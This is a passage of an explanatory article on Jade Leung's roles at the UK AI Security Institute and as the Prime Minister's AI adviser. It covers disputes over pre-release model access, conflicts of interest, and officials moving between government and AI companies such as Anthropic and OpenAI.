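Five months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The request became public on 24 September, in Leung's last week as chief technology officer. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, 2026,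 *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

Between those dates the government had no law it could use to get the models. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, on 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules to follow later. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems and punish those that refused, with little parliamentary scrutiny. She argued that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation was already delaying them, citing GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the United States. By her account, a developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company used its model.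 It is less clear that the law would cover a model nobody in Britain was using yet.

A month later, the institute still relied on companies' consent for access to their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The committee valued the institute's voluntary work with companies but warned that cooperation did not guarantee access before release. A legal power to require access would help more if a company refused for its own reasons than in a case like September's, when the companies' own government had asked them to wait.

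## Advising the Prime Minister, and people moving between government and AI companies, 2025 to 2026

On 15 August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, appointed Leung as his AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she succeeded Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. She stayed on as the institute's chief technology officer.

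The government set out her remit in a short notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She was to help the UK get ahead of other countries in benefiting from advanced AI and preparing for its impacts, and to work with Starmer on using AI for economic growth, a central aim of his Plan for Change. The notice did not mention safety or risk, although preparing for AI's impacts presumably included both.

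Leung reported directly to Starmer and to Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. The notice did not give the proportions. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle three weeks later.

### Promoting AI and testing it

The two jobs could conflict, because a growth policy built on AI needs the companies to invest in Britain, while the institute looks for faults in their products. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the institute depends on the companies' goodwill for access to models, so it already had a reason to stay on good terms with them. An adviser who also wanted their investment had a further reason not to embarrass them.

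The US government faced this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power. Critics persuaded Congress that promotion was weakening safety regulation, and in 1974 Congress voted to split the commission up. The comparison is limited because the institute grants no licences, so Leung could not have approved an unsafe AI system. She could have influenced which tests the institute ran, how much it published and what the Prime Minister heard about the results.

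There is also a case for combining the jobs. A prime minister deciding on data centres, government contracts and new laws needs advice from someone who knows the test results first-hand, and without one might rely on what the companies tell him. The AI Security Institute cannot make anyone act on its findings, so it gains influence if one of its leaders works in Downing Street. The institute presented the overlap as a strength, listing her adviser post on its website alongside its other leaders' experience in government and industry.

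Most of these benefits would remain if the institute's staff briefed a separate adviser. Combining the posts probably made the advice quicker and better informed but made the institute look somewhat less independent. There is no public sign that it softened the institute's work, and the institute published critical findings on safeguards four months after she became adviser. This is only modest reassurance, because advice to a prime minister is confidential and outsiders would not know if the institute had decided not to run a test.

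### Reactions to the appointment

UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025) reported that Clifford called Leung "a superb appointment (and a major upgrade on the last AI adviser…)", a joke at his own expense. According to BusinessCloud, he added that her experience in AI companies, venture capital and government would help make the UK an "AI winner". Clifford was not a neutral judge, because he had helped to lead the advisory board of the Taskforce that hired her. But his comment shows that a supporter of the growth agenda saw her as an ally rather than someone sent to slow it down.

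Later doubts were more about the institute than about Leung. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose and said it was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri were more favourable. They credited the institute with bringing top technical staff into government despite lower salaries, and noted that ten other countries had set up similar bodies. But they thought its way of working, built around early access to models, was under threat.

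In May 2026, Leung told The New York Times that she was uneasy about the pace of government. She had been advising the Prime Minister for nine months by then, which suggests that appointing an expert adviser had not been enough to solve the problem.

### What the government credited to her

When Leung's departure from the adviser post became public, the Cabinet Office announcement of her new roles included a tribute from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. He thanked her for "securing a landmark AI deal between the UK and Ukraine" and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK.

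AI Growth Zones are areas where the government speeds up planning permission and electricity connections for data centres. The government announced the policy in January 2025, when it accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford had written. Leung became adviser seven months later, so the idea was not hers. She may have helped to choose or set up zones announced later, such as those in North East England and North Wales, but Narayan did not describe her part.

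He gave even less detail about the Ukraine agreement, and did not say what it covered or give its date. "Securing" a deal could mean that she led the negotiations or that she advised the people who did. In the same announcement, the Cabinet Office more cautiously credited her with helping to shape the government's approach to advanced AI and supporting work on public services, national security and growth. This is probably the safer description of an adviser's job, because ministers take the decisions, large teams carry them out, and a farewell tribute isn't meant to divide the credit among them.

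### A new taskforce at the centre of government

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and reorganised technology policy within days. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that experts were divided over the changes, which scattered responsibility for technology across government. Science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

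On 24 July the government announced an AI Taskforce (2026), a unit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. It directs the government's whole AI strategy and promotes the use of AI across the public sector. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), its remit is to transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity. The government modelled it on the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, a small unit with clear accountability to the Prime Minister. It has no connection with the Frontier AI Taskforce that Leung joined in 2023, which assessed the dangers of frontier models.

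Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, chairs the unit and reports directly to Burnham. Narayan, who attends Cabinet, leads it as the responsible minister. In August the government chose Ollie Ilott, a former director of the institute, as the official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The unit reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo.

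Responsibility for the institute moved to the same office. The institute kept its own leadership, but the people responsible for it were now also responsible for getting AI into use. The reorganisation therefore combined promoting AI with testing it, as Leung had done in her own work. The arrangement has the same weakness as her double role and the same advantage, which is that test results can reach decision-makers quickly.

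### The change of roles in September 2026

On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (2026) and continue to give strategic advice on AI safety and security. She would also become a part-time distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University.

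Her new remit is narrower than the one she had under Starmer. It covers safety and security, while others handle growth and public services. She also gave up the technical leadership of the institute and did not return to an AI company. The change separated the two jobs she had combined, though the announcement did not give this as a reason.

The government promised to appoint a new AI adviser "in due course". A month later, EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) reported, citing The Guardian, that Burnham was still looking. Starmer's notice had not mentioned jobs, but the new adviser would help the government prepare for AI's effects on work, amid concern about junior professional jobs and new graduates. The adviser would also advise on frontier AI and its use in public services.

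The government does not appear to have named a successor in either post by early December 2026. The institute did have new directors, Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister. They wrote to Burnham as directors at the end of November, in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Their job is different from Leung's, since the institute had a director throughout her time as chief technology officer.

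### Clifford's move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026, three weeks before Leung changed roles, Anthropic announced that her predecessor, Clifford, would become its managing director for international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk scientific research. He had chaired it since it began in 2022.

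Clifford's reason for joining Anthropic resembled Leung's for moving the other way, from OpenAI to government. She had told TIME that decisions about AI should rest with a body that represents the public. He wrote that these decisions "shouldn't be made by any one actor", that people everywhere wanted a say, and that Anthropic took this seriously, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

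Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to his holding both posts. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's letter to Narayan of 4 September, she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest", since ARIA funds a good deal of research that involves AI. She asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal (staying out of the decisions concerned).

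ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic and held commercial licences with it and other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled those discussions and that Clifford had no sight of them. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* raised the further problem that an ARIA chair sees confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Recusal does not help much with this, because a person who stays out of a decision may still know things useful to his employer.

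Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out. Onwurah called the decision right but said important questions remained (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

The government had already considered the conflict and judged it manageable. The science minister Chris McDonald (2026) replied to Onwurah that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use information from ARIA to help the company. At the government's request, he was to remain as chair until 6 November under further safeguards, which ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department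 every fortnight.

A department does not usually need stricter rules for a two-month handover than for an open-ended appointment, so either the August safeguards were too weak or the later ones were partly a response to public criticism. The Next Web noted that no one has accused Clifford of acting improperly. Officials judged the conflict by whether they could control it, while MPs also cared about how it would look to the public.

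### Other moves

Several other people from British politics have gone to AI companies, after very different intervals:

| | Post in public life | Company role | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Osborne | Chancellor until 2016 | OpenAI, leading its work with governments, from the end of 2025 | More than nine years |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff until July 2024 | Anthropic, external affairs | More than 11 months |
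| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister until July 2024 | Anthropic, senior adviser | About 15 months |
| Matt Clifford | Prime Minister's AI adviser until July 2025, and chair of ARIA | Anthropic, international affairs | 13 months as adviser, none as chair |

Osborne must have had little confidential knowledge of current AI policy to offer OpenAI. He is more likely to be useful to the company for his contacts and his understanding of how governments work. Clifford had left the adviser post much more recently and knew the policy in detail. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told The Guardian that someone who takes such knowledge to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Brake's objection would apply even if Clifford had left ARIA first.

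Paul Christiano has moved in both directions between AI companies and government. He led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as people intend, left in 2021, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team became the testing group METR. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of Leung's institute. He later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

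Christiano's board seat differs from the jobs in the table because a director of the foundation is supposed to oversee the company, not represent it to governments. He has also spent much of his career on the dangers of AI, so he may strengthen that oversight. But he is a former government tester who now helps govern a company whose models the government tests, and his successors may find it awkward to criticise that company.

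### The rules on leaving and arriving

The UK's business appointment rules apply to former ministers and civil servants, usually for up to two years after they leave. They must ask for approval before taking a job that raises concerns, and can face a waiting period or conditions such as a ban on lobbying the government. Departments decide most officials' cases. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on cases involving ministers and the most senior officials, but could not stop anyone from taking a job. The government closed it in October 2025 and passed its work to other bodies. A reform has since added financial sanctions, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter, *Letter from Baroness Anderson, Parliamentary Secretary* (2026).

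In its *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments accepted that Booth-Smith had probably seen sensitive information that could help any AI company. It thought the risk was limited because more than 11 months had passed, the government had changed, another department was responsible for AI regulation, and the Cabinet Office did not think he knew anything particularly sensitive. An AI adviser who also helped to run the institute would be a much harder case, because she would have known about both policy and unreleased models, and a few months' wait would do less to make that knowledge out of date.

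For Clifford, McDonald relied on the code of conduct for board members of public bodies rather than these rules, because the question was whether Clifford could keep a public post, not whether he could take a private one. Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked more broadly in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies. McDonald told Onwurah that he had asked officials to look at a narrower question, how his own department managed conflicts of interest.

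None of these rules on leaving government covers people who arrive from companies. A recruit such as Leung has to declare her interests, but the business appointment rules do not impose a waiting period on her or require her to stay out of matters involving her old employer. American federal ethics rules go further and generally keep a new official out of specific matters involving an employer she left within the past year, unless her agency authorises her to take part.

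A rule like that would have kept Leung out of decisions about testing OpenAI's models until October 2024, five months after she became chief technology officer. It would have addressed some of the worries about capture, but it would also have stopped the institute from using her knowledge of OpenAI in its first year, when it was still working out how to deal with the company.
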